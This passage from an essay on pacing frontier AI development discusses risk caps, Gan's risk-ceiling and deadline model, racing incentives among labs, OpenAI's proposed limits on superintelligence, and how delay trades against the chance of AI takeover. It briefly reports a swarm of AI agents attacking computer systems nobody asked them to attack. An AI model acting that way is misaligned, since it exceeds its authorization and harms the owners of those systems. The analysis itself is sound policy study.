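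The group prefers the limit on risk if assessors can judge risk well, because it rewards companies for making development safer, not just slower. In its worked example, going at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A limit on risk reduces this to about 40 percent. The group admits that even its 1 percent cap would be enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

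The time available depends mainly on China, which the group estimates would catch up in about a year if American companies halted. An international agreement could extend this to years or even decades.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

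He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating standards and speed limits among democracies, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. Current models are far more useful to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers Barnett, since companies would still learn from experience as they kept building and testing models.

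In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, but he still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. His reasons for building AI are cures, prosperity and keeping authoritarian states from building it first, none of which depends on counting future people in other galaxies.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. That is a good reason for outsiders to set and enforce the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are a bad idea.

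### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk low and to stay ahead of a rival. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The chance of catastrophe per month is

λ = (h + k × g) × exp(−S),

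where h is the state risk of operating the current model, g is the speed at which capability rises, k is the step risk per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained early keeps protecting later models.

The numerical scenario rests on assumptions that Gan presents as judgements and not as estimates:

- Full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's example.
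- Danger rises steeply with capability, and three-quarters of it comes in the last three months.
- At its usual 5 percent share of computing power, each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan chose this rate so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.
- Computing power doubles every six months.
- The danger ends once AI surpasses top experts.

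The ceiling on risk is about 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline allows each stage of development to be at most 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take about 17. The laboratory has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

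Gan's solution is to learn first and then follow the original development path. For a year, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety. By the end of the year, it has four times as much, so it can develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety or customers. The table compares this plan and two cheaper versions with development at full speed. The productivity figures are multiples of Gan's assumed rate.

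| Policy | Research productivity needed to keep both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | promises fail | 75% | none |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69, 2% at 1 | 13% |
| Learn for a year, then return to the usual safety share | 1.08 | 9% at 1, but the ceiling fails | 4.7% |
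| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% |

Comparing 8 percent with 75 percent makes the slower plan look slightly worse than it should. The 8 percent figure is based on less productive safety research than the 75 percent figure, and full speed would be even more dangerous under that same assumption.

The weakest input is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan took it from another group's guess about what regulation could achieve, so the model's results are not evidence for that guess. The results also assume that lessons from early models still apply to much stronger ones. If half of those lessons no longer applied, the plan would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory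 would spend longer operating dangerous models. Restricting AI research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

The starting risk is also contested. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The ceiling alone provides little protection, since a laboratory could stay just below it for 30 months and still face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The low figures in the table result from the safety research, which keeps the risk far below the ceiling for most of that time.

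### Companies that race against their own interests

Gan assumes that laboratories obey the rules. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study how companies divide their spending between speed and safety. Dividing the industry's resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk that AGI causes disaster. Above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

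Racing to build AGI can be rational for each company. Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster worth −30 to every company, and is otherwise worth 10 to the company that builds it. Building it is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. Letting a rival build it is worth −9, because the company faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the gain. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

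Companies in this position could gain from a binding agreement even if they cared only about profit. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which is a commitment to human self-government. If a utilitarian thought AI would use the galaxies as well as people would, they could not share this commitment on cosmic grounds.

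Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan warned that the measure ignores later training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code, and that companies could game it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, uses data from models with downloadable weights to estimate that capping this measure could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Even that could give safety researchers valuable time, but a cap that companies can work around would not reliably provide it.

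### When the galaxies change the answer

The case for each of these proposals doesn't depend on cosmic stakes if its supporters are right about how much it would improve safety. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, people alive today should accept a year's delay that cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In the AI Futures Project's example, a delay of roughly a year cuts the risk by 35 points. On an impersonal view, if a takeover would leave the galaxies worthless, that reduction would more than double the chance of a good future, from 25 to 60 percent, and would justify the delay even if it meant losing half the galaxies.

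The views disagree when delay would reduce the risk only slightly. If someone estimates the total risk from AI at 0.1 percent, no delay can reduce it by more than 0.1 percentage points, so waiting a year would do people alive today more harm than good. On the impersonal view, the wait is still well worth it, because even a reduction of one in five billion would justify it. The required reduction is about one in five million if AI would use the galaxies nearly as well as humans would and humans would probably lose control later anyway.

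The same split appears in Gan's scenario if we remove the rival and let the laboratory keep learning. At the assumed productivity, a year of learning leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. By Gan's equations, a second year would lower that chance by about one percentage point, which is close to break-even for people alive today. A third year would lower it by only about a twentieth of a point. For people alive today, that reduction would be far too small to justify another 62 million deaths, but on the impersonal view it would be worth over two million times as much as the galaxies lost to the delay.
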